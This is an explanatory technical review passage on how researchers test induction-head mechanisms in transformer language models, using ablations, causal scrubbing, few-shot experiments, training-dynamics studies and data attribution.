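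Olsson and colleagues ran the model twice so that removing a head would not change later attention patterns. They saved every attention pattern in the first run, then set one head's output to zero in the second run and forced all heads to use the saved patterns. In the standard circuit, a previous-token head contributes mainly through the induction head's keys. With the patterns fixed, the induction head still attends from "blue" to "run", so the previous-token head appears unimportant. Comparing this result with an ordinary ablation shows how much a head contributes by changing later heads' attention patterns.

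Blocking attention means setting the chosen scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which reduces the weights on those positions to zero and increases the other weights in the row. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the induction target, 0.06 to the start token and 0.04 to other tokens. Blocking attention to the target raises the start token's weight to 0.60 and the other tokens' to 0.40, ten times their previous values, so it can do more harm than removing the head.

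With an idealised pattern, the researcher writes the attention weights by hand and lets the OV circuit run as usual. A common way to report the result is the share of the loss difference that the pattern recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss with the head removed, with the replacement in place, or with no change. At 100%, the handwritten rule does as well as the real pattern, and at 0% it does no better than removing the head.

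### What each mechanism predicts

Removing an earlier head can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same stripe in a later head's attention pattern. The predicted effect of the removal follows from each mechanism's circuit, and testing it requires letting later attention patterns change.

| Earlier head removed | Shifted keys | Pointer arithmetic | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Stripe disappears | Stripe remains | Stripe remains |
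| Duplicate-token head | Stripe mostly remains | Stripe disappears | Stripe remains |

A stripe that survives the removal of one previous-token head is weak evidence against shifted keys, because models often have several such heads. In GPT-2 small, changing the attention of head 4.11 alone had little effect on copying. Removing previous-token heads cumulatively, starting with the strongest, is a better test.

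A stripe's disappearance can also be misleading. Early heads leave traces of position in the residual stream too, so removing several of them might blur a fixed-offset stripe. One can check for this by measuring a known fixed-offset head in the same run.

Removing a duplicate-token head can also damage a shifted-key circuit, since the later head's query may include the duplicate-token head's output. A more careful test is to leave the head in place but force it to attend only to the current token. In the running example, a first-layer duplicate-token head would then read "blue" at position 8 instead of position 3. The token is the same in both places, so a shifted-key circuit should hardly change. A pointer circuit would retrieve position 8 instead of position 3 and move forward to position 9, which is not yet available.

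Blocking and idealised patterns do not separate these mechanisms, because all of them lead the later head to the same place.

### Ablations in small models

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from small models with one to six layers, holding later attention patterns fixed. They tested the models on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

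In attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but Olsson and colleagues consider this only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism. Removing a head can push an MLP neuron's input out of its usual range and break the neuron, even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP may also combine the outputs of two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing one head at a time would understate the importance of both.

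For most of the other heads, removing the head increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context, so when damage weakens its general knowledge, it has more left to learn from the context. The measure can therefore rise even when the model gets worse. For example, suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If removing a head raises these losses to 3.3 and 2.8, the difference grows to 0.5, although the model predicts worse at both positions.

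In the six-layer model with MLPs, however, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why. They did not run ablations on their large models because doing so would have taken too much compute. They estimated that a full set of ablations takes about 10,000 times as much compute for a model with 1,000 times as many parameters.

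These ablations test whether heads with a high prefix-matching score matter, not how those heads find their targets. But they were run on ordinary text, where repeated phrases occur at many distances. A head that always attended P − 1 positions back would have helped little on such text, so the large effects are some evidence against a fixed offset.

### Recovering the loss with handwritten patterns

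In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing whole attention patterns in two-layer attention-only models. These models often had one previous-token head and one induction head.

| Head | Handwritten rule | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attend exactly one position back | 99% |
| Induction | Attend to the first token and to exact one-token matches | About 65% |
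| Induction | The same, plus matches on two tokens | About 75% |

The first result suggests that the irregularities in the previous-token head's attention hardly affect the loss. Both kinds of match together leave about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, and Scherlis does not identify the source. Longer matches and matches on similar words could account for some of it. The handwritten rule may also divide attention incorrectly between several matches, or between a match and the first token.

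Neither result shows how the induction head finds a match, because the researcher supplies the attention pattern, and a pointer circuit with the same pattern would get the same score. Scherlis's evidence for shifted keys is a separate observation that K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the induction head's QK circuit.

The method could also compare rival mechanisms on the same head. If a pattern with one fixed offset recovers little of the difference on ordinary text and exact matching recovers most of it, a fixed offset is a poor explanation. Uniform attention to all earlier tokens would test frequency-driven copying in the same way.

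### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* develops a more general form of this test. An explanation of a model implies that some of the model's internal values don't matter. If the explanation is right, replacing those values with ones from an unrelated text should not change the model's behaviour.

*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model with one previous-token head and two induction heads. The researchers measured the loss after tokens for which induction usually improves predictions beyond bigram statistics. Running both induction heads on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table gives the share of this difference that each explanation recovered when it restricted the queries, keys or values separately, and all three together.

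| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard two-head circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Extends queries and keys to the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves the previous-token head and three duplicate-token heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
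| 4. As 2, but treats the duplicate-token heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, with special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three. For the standard circuit, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. One would expect this if the head needs its query, key and value to be right at the same time, because modest errors in each would then compound into a large one.

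The standard circuit therefore leaves out much of what these heads use. The biggest gap is in the query, which includes the current token after first-layer heads have processed it. Some of those first-layer heads are duplicate-token heads. For example, head 0.2 attends from one occurrence of "Democratic" to all the others. Each copy has the same embedding in the first layer, so attending to an earlier copy produces nearly the same output as attending to the current one.

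Testing that idea with the fourth explanation recovers 97% for the query, so these duplicate-token heads help describe the current token. They can't supply a pointer, because this model also keeps position embeddings out of the residual stream. Losing a stripe after removing duplicate-token heads is therefore not conclusive evidence of pointer arithmetic.

The keys depend on irregularities in the previous-token head. At "ve" in "I've", the head skips the apostrophe and attends to "I", and it often behaves unusually after "a" or "an". The two replacements differ, which could explain why this seems to conflict with Scherlis's 99%. A pattern from an unrelated text may direct attention away from the previous token at the position that matters, which makes it a worse replacement than exact previous-token attention.

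The third explanation recovers the most loss but is less informative than the fifth, because it lets four heads operate normally. A high percentage is more impressive when the explanation permits less. The score is also an average, so errors on different tokens can cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided this by using a token-by-token comparison.

Some of the remainder may come from matches on related words, since head 0.2 also attends from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party". The researchers think the induction heads probably do other things too. When they included all tokens instead of only those selected for induction, the explanations recovered less of the loss.

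### Few-shot tasks without induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested larger models on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains several solved examples. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by replacing each head's output with its average on long passages of ordinary prose. This removed about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 or 69 in InternLM2-20B. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

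In one task, the model had to distinguish sequences such as "X H X H" from random letters. In another, it had to distinguish pairs such as "grape shark" (fruit and animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and profession). The labels were "Foo" and "Bar", so the model could not use their meaning to find the answer. No example in the word-pair task contained a word from the test pair. The table gives accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would score 50%.

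| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 1% blocked | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3% blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

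Removing induction heads hurt performance much more than removing random heads. The same was mostly true on ordinary language tasks, though hate-speech detection was an exception. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% eliminated 63.8% of the benefit of examples when the model had to classify sentences as subjective or objective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none.

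The blocked columns show the results when Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but prevented induction-like attention. In the letter task, each label, colon and line break could no longer attend to the tokens that followed earlier tokens of the same kind. At the final colon, for example, the heads could not attend to the earlier labels. In the word task, the block also covered the word categories, so a fruit could not attend to the words after earlier fruits.

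In Llama-3-8B, blocking did somewhat less damage than removal in these rows, but in InternLM2-20B it consistently did more. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on the induction pattern. The additional damage could also come from redistributed attention, since a blocked head still copies, but from the wrong positions, while a removed head contributes only its average output.

Blocking these entries gives better evidence that they matter than removing the heads does. However, it stops each head from using the earlier labels at all, whether it found them by matching the colon or by looking for labels in general. Blocking the same number of other positions in the same heads would be a useful control. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they identified the heads by behaviour and that their experiments can't show whether other mechanisms contribute.

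### When the removed heads have two functions

Yin and Steinhardt reached a different conclusion in 2025 after comparing induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they took each head's average output on normal few-shot prompts and inserted it while the model processed prompts with shuffled answers. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

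Yin and Steinhardt then removed 1% to 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing the top function-vector heads lowered it even more. Some heads ranked highly on both scores, so they repeated the experiment while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads was then about as harmful as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

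A head with two functions can thus make induction look important when removing the head hurts performance because its other function is lost. This could explain part of Crosbie and Shutova's result, but probably not all of it. In the seven models where the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads don't overlap, sparing the top function-vector heads changes nothing until one removes more than 2% of all heads. Crosbie and Shutova found large effects after removing 1%, although in models that Yin and Steinhardt did not study.

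Blocking induction-like attention does not settle the matter either. A head whose only relevant function is to carry task information may collect that information from the earlier labels, so making those labels unavailable could disrupt this function too.

The choice of tasks may matter more than the overlap. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label occurs several times in the prompt, so copying is useful. Yin and Steinhardt describe the target output as absent from the prompt. If it is absent, an induction head cannot copy it, and a model would have to use its knowledge of the task.

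The averages also differ, because Crosbie and Shutova averaged over prose and Yin and Steinhardt averaged over few-shot prompts. Averaging over few-shot prompts preserves whatever a head outputs on all such prompts. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference in results, because Yin and Steinhardt report similar findings when they set the outputs to zero or replaced them with those of other heads.

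The choice of measure helps explain why Yin and Steinhardt's results differ from Olsson and colleagues' earlier ones. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap was smaller in larger models. When they measured few-shot accuracy, function-vector heads mattered more. "In-context learning" therefore refers to different abilities in the two experiments, and a head can matter for one and not the other.

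Later work suggests that architecture also matters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment with the same kind of exclusion, including on models that gain layers during training and models that reuse the same layers. At larger ablation fractions, both depended more on induction heads than an ordinary model did. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all three, so Yin and Steinhardt's ranking held.

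Some heads also change function during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that many strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be an early version of the function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions and divide their attention between them, but this does not easily explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter so much. Under either explanation, a fading induction stripe is not evidence that a head is becoming less useful.

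### Compensation by other heads

If removing a head has little effect, that may only mean that other heads can do the same job. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* found that removing one induction head had little effect on pattern recognition, while removing more than three effectively disabled it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set all induction heads to zero and tested models on synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, but one with 3 billion stayed above it. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

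*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much repeating a random block improves a model's predictions. Removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated up to 63.7% of this improvement, depending on the model. The effect was smallest in GPT-2 medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 large (3.6%). These two models could evidently copy without those heads, even though the heads may have clear stripes in their attention patterns.

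The study also removed a larger group in which induction heads are concentrated, with and without the top five. Comparing such results can show how the parts are related:

- If either part can do the job alone, removing one has little effect and removing both has a large one. The separate effects add up to *less* than the combined effect.
- If the job requires both parts, removing either has a large effect. The separate effects add up to *more* than the combined effect.

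In the four models where the top five heads mattered on their own, the separate effects added up to much more than the combined effect. That fits a circuit whose parts depend on one another, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head.

Large groups of heads are hard to control for. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of 1,024 heads, and removing it eliminated 97.1% of the improvement. Removing the same number of heads from outside the group eliminated only 2.9%, but this control was not matched by layer, so the layers might matter more than the particular heads. A control matched by layer eliminated 90.5%, because it had to include 222 heads from the group itself.

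The choice of random heads affects smaller experiments too. Crosbie and Shutova matched their random heads to the induction heads by layer, but the random sample could have included weaker induction heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* excluded the heads with the top 300 induction scores from its random sample, which avoids that problem but should increase the contrast with the top heads.

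*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several explanations for apparent compensation after heads are removed, not all of which involve backup heads. In the two-name completion task, backup heads become active when researchers remove the main ones, and heads that normally oppose the answer also oppose it less. Other work attributes part of the effect to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and can amplify the remaining components when a large one is removed.

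The paper argues that much of the opposition is already present in the intact model. Suppose an induction head adds 6 to the logit of "run", and a later copy suppression head subtracts a third of that, or 2, in response. Removing the induction head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 4 instead of 6. The difference of 2 looks like compensation, although no other head has taken over the copying.

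Measuring each remaining head's direct effect on the target's logit before and after the removal can help tell these cases apart. A backup head should start to raise the logit, and its attention to the induction target may increase. A suppression head should lower the logit less than before. If neither effect changes much but the logit still falls less than expected, rescaling or a later MLP is a more likely cause.

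## Using training dynamics as evidence

A finished model doesn't show how its heads formed, so researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and run the same tests on each one. The order in which behaviours appear can support or weaken an explanation of the stripe. Changing the training can show whether one behaviour depends on another.

### The phase change

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues tracked prefix-matching scores and in-context learning in 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, both rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before this window, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. A difference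 of 0.4 nats corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability, compared with 1.16 times for 0.15 nats.)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improves sharply. It calls this period the phase change. The phase change also appears as a bump in the otherwise smooth and gradually flattening training loss curve. In large models, it comes 1% to 2% of the way through training. One-layer models, which don't form induction heads, had no bump.

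No scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings coincided with the period when induction heads formed, and small models trained on different data went through the same change. When Olsson and colleagues compared predictions from before and after this period, most of the differences involved repeated text.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes a confound in this evidence. When induction heads form, a model may be learning how to pass information from one layer's heads to the next. Many other multi-head circuits could then form at the same time and account for part of the improvement in in-context learning. The timing is also less precise in the large models, which had only about 15 checkpoints each.

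The constant 0.4-nat gap in loss after the phase change doesn't show that the mechanism stays the same. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so a model may need additional mechanisms to maintain the same gap from a lower starting point.

Timing is even weaker evidence of how a head finds its match. In a model that could use either shifted keys or pointer arithmetic, the prefix-matching score would rise in the same way whichever one the model used.

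### Smeared keys

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head can match on the previous token without help from an earlier head. Each head *h* gets one additional trainable number, $\alpha^h$, which mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

The function σ converts $\alpha^h$ into a number between 0 and 1. In the running example, suppose the query at the second "blue" scores 6 against the original key of "blue" and 0 against every other key.

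| σ(α) | Score at position 3 (blue) | Score at position 4 (run) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | Duplicate-token head |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | Induction head |

Changing this one number is therefore enough to turn a duplicate-token head into an induction head.

With smeared keys, one-layer models showed the improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier than usual.

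This intervention is stronger evidence than timing alone because the researchers controlled the cause. When they made previous-token information available in the keys, the improvement shifted accordingly. The one-layer result also addresses much of the confound. The improvement still appears in a one-layer model, which cannot form a circuit that composes heads across layers because it has no later heads to use the first heads' output.

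Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large improvement, but they warn against applying this conclusion too confidently to large models, where other mechanisms may contribute. Smeared keys could also help with other computations that need the previous token's identity, such as counting what followed each token. Copying at a fixed offset or by frequency doesn't need this information, so neither easily explains the result.

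The experiment shows that shifted keys are enough, but not that a model would build them on its own, since the new architecture provides them. It therefore doesn't show whether an unmodified model uses shifted keys or pointers.

### Identifying each stage from the model's predictions

It's hard to write down exactly what each rival mechanism would predict on ordinary text. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* avoids this problem by using Markov chains, each with its own random probabilities, as D'Angelo and colleagues later did. In most of these chains, the next token depends only on the current one, and there are only two or three tokens.

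For example, after the sequence "A A A A A A A B B B", a uniform guess gives A a probability of 0.5, and token counts give it 0.7. Pair counts, with one added to each, give it 0.25, because B has followed B twice and A has never followed B.

One can then compare the model's output with each candidate using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. If the model gives token *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and the candidate gives it *q*(*x*), the divergence is

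$$D = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.66.

| Candidate | Probability of A | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.50 | 0.052 |
| Token counts | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Pair counts | 0.25 | 0.372 |

On this sequence, the model's predictions are closest to those based on token counts. Averaging over many sequences makes the comparison reliable, and repeating it at every checkpoint shows when the model's strategy changes.

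In the study, two-layer models began with uniform guesses and soon matched the token-count predictor. After a long plateau, they moved quickly to pair counts. One-layer models never made this second transition. When the next token depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform guesses, token counts, pair counts and triple counts. Models with one head per layer did no better than pair counts.

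This comparison identifies the rule a model follows but not the circuit that implements it, since shifted keys and pointer arithmetic could both produce pair counts. The attention patterns distinguished the two circuits. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as the shifted-key circuit requires.

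The method also depends on the list of candidates. If even the smallest divergence is well above zero, the model is probably doing something that isn't on the list. To investigate a suspicious stripe, one could add a rule that copies at a fixed lag and one that copies only from the most recent match.

Models learned pair counts faster, and without the long plateau, when the researchers trained them on chains where token counts carry no information. In a chain with two tokens, for example, giving both the same probability of repeating means that each makes up half of a long sequence. The models learned faster even when the test used the original kind of sequence. The simpler solution, using token counts, therefore seems to delay the better one, using pair counts, and an early stage is not necessarily a building block for a later one.

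The order in which the attention patterns appear can also differ from the order in which the layers learn. In a simplified version of the model, the first training step pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens, and the first layer starts to favour the previous token only after the second step. The evidence for this order is less clear in full transformers. If it holds in them, the later head may learn to match tokens long before its stripe appears, since the stripe can't appear until the previous-token head forms and provides something to match.

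The first layer also goes through an intermediate stage in which it attends more to all odd lags (1, 3, 5 and so on), although only a lag of 1 is useful. Real transformers showed this pattern shortly before the final drop in loss. A head with several positional stripes at one checkpoint may therefore be an unfinished previous-token head.

### From a fixed offset to matching

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, analyse mathematically why matching tends to develop late. Their simplified transformer has to produce two outputs for a sequence of *L* random numbers:

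$$f(X) = \left(\frac{r}{1+r}\,x_{L-2},\;\; \frac{1}{1+r}\,\mathrm{IH}(X)\right)$$

IH(*X*) is the output of an ideal induction head, and *r* is the weight of the first part relative to the second. Wang and colleagues call the first part a 4-gram because it predicts the next token from the last three. But it always copies the token two positions before the current one, so the analysis is about copying from a fixed offset rather than learned n-gram statistics.

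They train the first layer until it becomes a previous-token head, then freeze it and train two heads in the second layer. One head can use only position and the other only matching. Training goes through four phases:

1. The model learns most of the fixed-offset part, while its error on the induction part hardly changes.
2. Progress on induction stays on a plateau.
3. The induction head emerges quickly.
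4. Both parts converge to the correct answer.

If the weights start at a small value *s*, and *w* is the strength of matching in the target, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{(1+r)^2\,L\,\ln(1/s)}{w^2}$$

Doubling the sequence length therefore about doubles the plateau. Raising *r* from 1 to 3 makes it about four times as long.

The delay has two causes. First, the positional score depends on a single trainable number, which can grow at a steady rate from the start, while the matching score depends on a query weight multiplied by a key weight. Each of these weights grows at a rate proportional to the other, and both start close to zero, so they grow very slowly at first. Second, the induction part contributes little to the initial loss, especially in long sequences, so improving it can lower the loss only a little.

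The matching weights grow exponentially, which can make a gradual process look sudden. For example, a weight that starts at 0.01 and doubles every 1,000 steps reaches 0.08 after 3,000 steps and 0.64 after 6,000. About half of the increase comes in the last 1,000 steps. An abrupt rise in the induction score is therefore not evidence of an abrupt cause.

Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, training both layers at once. The positional parameters grew first. The query and key weights grew slowly, then roughly exponentially as the loss left its plateau. This fits the theory, but the researchers measured the overall size of the query and key weights, which doesn't show that those weights implement induction.

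The theory also assumes a fully formed previous-token head, so it leaves out any delay that arises because each layer's learning depends on the other's. Its guarantee that the model eventually learns to match depends on the target containing a part that requires matching. When position alone is enough, as in the training data of Kawata and colleagues, the model may never learn to match.

### When the two heads form

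If the stripe comes from shifted keys, a previous-token head should appear in an earlier layer, either before the stripe or together with it. If it comes from pointer arithmetic, the earlier head should be a duplicate-token head. A fixed offset implies no particular earlier head. A match with one of these predictions is only weak evidence, because models can develop previous-token heads for other purposes, such as combining the pieces of a word.

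*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* uses a task that most rival mechanisms can't solve. The context consists of random vectors, and the query is a noisy version of one of them. The model has to output a transformed version of the vector that followed the original. The vectors are new in every sequence, so the model can't rely on learned associations or frequencies. The match is at a random position, so attending at a fixed offset rarely finds it. The task does allow matching on similarity, since the query isn't an exact copy. In the main example, its correlation with the matching vector is about 0.69.

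In one two-layer model, no head had a notable previous-token or induction score at step 120. By step 200, after the loss had dropped, heads in the first layer had high previous-token scores and heads in the second had high induction scores. We would expect this if the induction heads used shifted keys, but the 80-step gap is too long to show which type of head formed first.

That comparison comes from a single run. In broader tests on models with 2 to 32 layers, whenever a model solved the task, the highest scores of both types rose as the loss dropped. One-layer models also developed somewhat higher scores, but they never solved the task. A rising attention score is therefore not enough to show that a working circuit has formed.

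Scores from such short sequences also need a baseline. With eight context vectors, an untrained head gives the induction target about 0.125 of its attention and has a previous-token score of about 0.34.

Finding out which part of the circuit delays the rest requires controlling that part during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* does this by clamping, which means forcing one component to behave in a fixed way while the rest of the model learns. In its task, the model sees two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then sees one of the characters again and has to give the matching label. The labels change between sequences, so the model can't memorise them, and copying the label from a fixed offset would be right only half the time.

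If clamping the previous-token step so that it works perfectly from the start removes the plateau, learning that step caused the delay. If the plateau remains, the delay must come from learning to match or copy. Checkpoints alone can't distinguish these cases, because all the parts may seem to appear at once.

*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment on a 1-billion-parameter language model. The researchers took the output of layer 4 at training step 5,000, when that layer had previous-token heads but no induction heads, and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads were also among the top prefix-matching heads at the end of training.

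A score of 0.122 is still far below that of a working induction head, but it suggests that some heads are biased towards prefix matching from the beginning and respond as soon as previous-token information is available. Because the experiment inserted all of layer 4's output, it doesn't prove that the previous-token heads alone caused the increase.

### Training without a reward for copying

If other kinds of in-context learning depend on induction heads, discouraging copying during training should damage those kinds too. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training two models with 1 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. They trained one model in the usual way. For the other, called Hapax, a token didn't count towards the loss if it completed a pair that had already occurred in the context. If "cup seven" occurs twice, for example, the second "seven" stays in the input but doesn't count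 towards the loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

In relative terms, Hapax was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences of 25 tokens. Its results on few-shot tasks were mixed.

| Task, with five examples | Ordinary model | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Present tense to past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% |
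| News topic | 34.5% | 7.4% |

Hapax did worse on 23 of 24 tasks where the answer has to come from the prompt, but better on 13 of 21 tasks where the model has to produce something new. These counts include only tasks with a statistically significant difference.

Some of Hapax's worst results on the second kind of task came when there were few possible answers and the correct label often appeared in the examples. When the researchers used only examples without the correct answer, Hapax did better on 24 of 25 tasks. The ordinary model had evidently gained some of its advantage by copying labels.

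In Hapax, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th became negative, meaning that later tokens were harder to predict. But on tokens that copying couldn't predict, this difference was slightly larger than in the ordinary model, and it grew gradually with no phase change. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed in 2022 therefore seems to reflect mainly better copying of repeated text, and is weak evidence about other kinds of in-context learning. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that the loss difference and few-shot accuracy depend on different heads.

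Hapax still developed some prefix matching. The average score of its top ten heads was 0.40, compared with 0.61 in the ordinary model, and one head scored close to 1. But on repeated random tokens, six of those ten heads lowered the probability of the correct token.

Under the training rule, a token counts towards the loss only if it has never followed the current token before, so the induction prediction is wrong at every position that counts. A head that finds the token that followed the current one earlier and lowers its logit, much as a copy suppression head does, would therefore improve the model's predictions.

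The study shows that many few-shot abilities can develop with much less copying, but it doesn't show that they can develop without prefix matching. Hapax also kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy at repeating random tokens, so its remaining induction may have helped with some tasks.

A stricter version also excluded pairs of similar tokens, which removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. Copying accuracy fell by 89%, and the model did worse than the ordinary one on 18 of 24 tasks that required new answers. This could mean those abilities need some copying, but the model also had less than half as many tokens to learn from.

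### Tracing heads to training examples

Instead of changing the loss for a whole class of tokens, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* looks for the individual training samples that help a head form. It estimates the influence of a sample *z* as

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla f$$

Here *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the sample, and *f* measures how well the head performs its task. The gradients (∇) show how each quantity changes with the head's weights. *H* contains the second derivatives of the training loss and adjusts for how sensitive that loss is to each change in the weights. A sample has high influence if training on it should improve the head's performance.

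These scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by retraining four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and changing the data during the period when the heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating randomly chosen samples had little effect. The models eventually reached similar induction scores, so the influential samples affect when the heads form more than whether they form.

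The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, code and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". They were spread evenly through training, and samples from before or after the period when the heads formed were also influential when the researchers moved them into it. Induction scores still rose when 95% of the samples in that period didn't count toward training. The phase change therefore doesn't seem to need a sudden change in the data, which is consistent with the slow exponential growth in Wang and colleagues' analysis.

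Comparing influential training samples with random ones shows that the influential samples matter, but not why. They might contain more repeated bigrams, in which case any text with as much repetition would have the same effect. A control has to match the two groups on how often their bigrams repeat, so that only their influence scores differ. If both groups then sped up the formation of induction heads equally, the scores would reflect nothing more specific than repetition.

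Repetitive text can also encourage the wrong mechanism. A string like "AczgAczgAczg" has a constant period, so a model can predict it by copying the character four positions back. The researchers generated synthetic training text from the patterns in their influential samples, and training on it raised the final induction scores by 10% to 16%. The same approach could compare text that has a constant period with text whose repeated segments are reordered. If training on constant periods produced an attention stripe that did not follow reordered segments, the model would have learned from that data to copy by position.

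The changes to the data also affected in-context learning, measured as the difference between the loss at the 500th token and the average loss over the first 50. It improved when induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later. The study presents this as direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but acknowledges that other factors could be involved. Repetitive samples might also strengthen other circuits, and the Hapax results suggest this kind of measure mostly captures copying.
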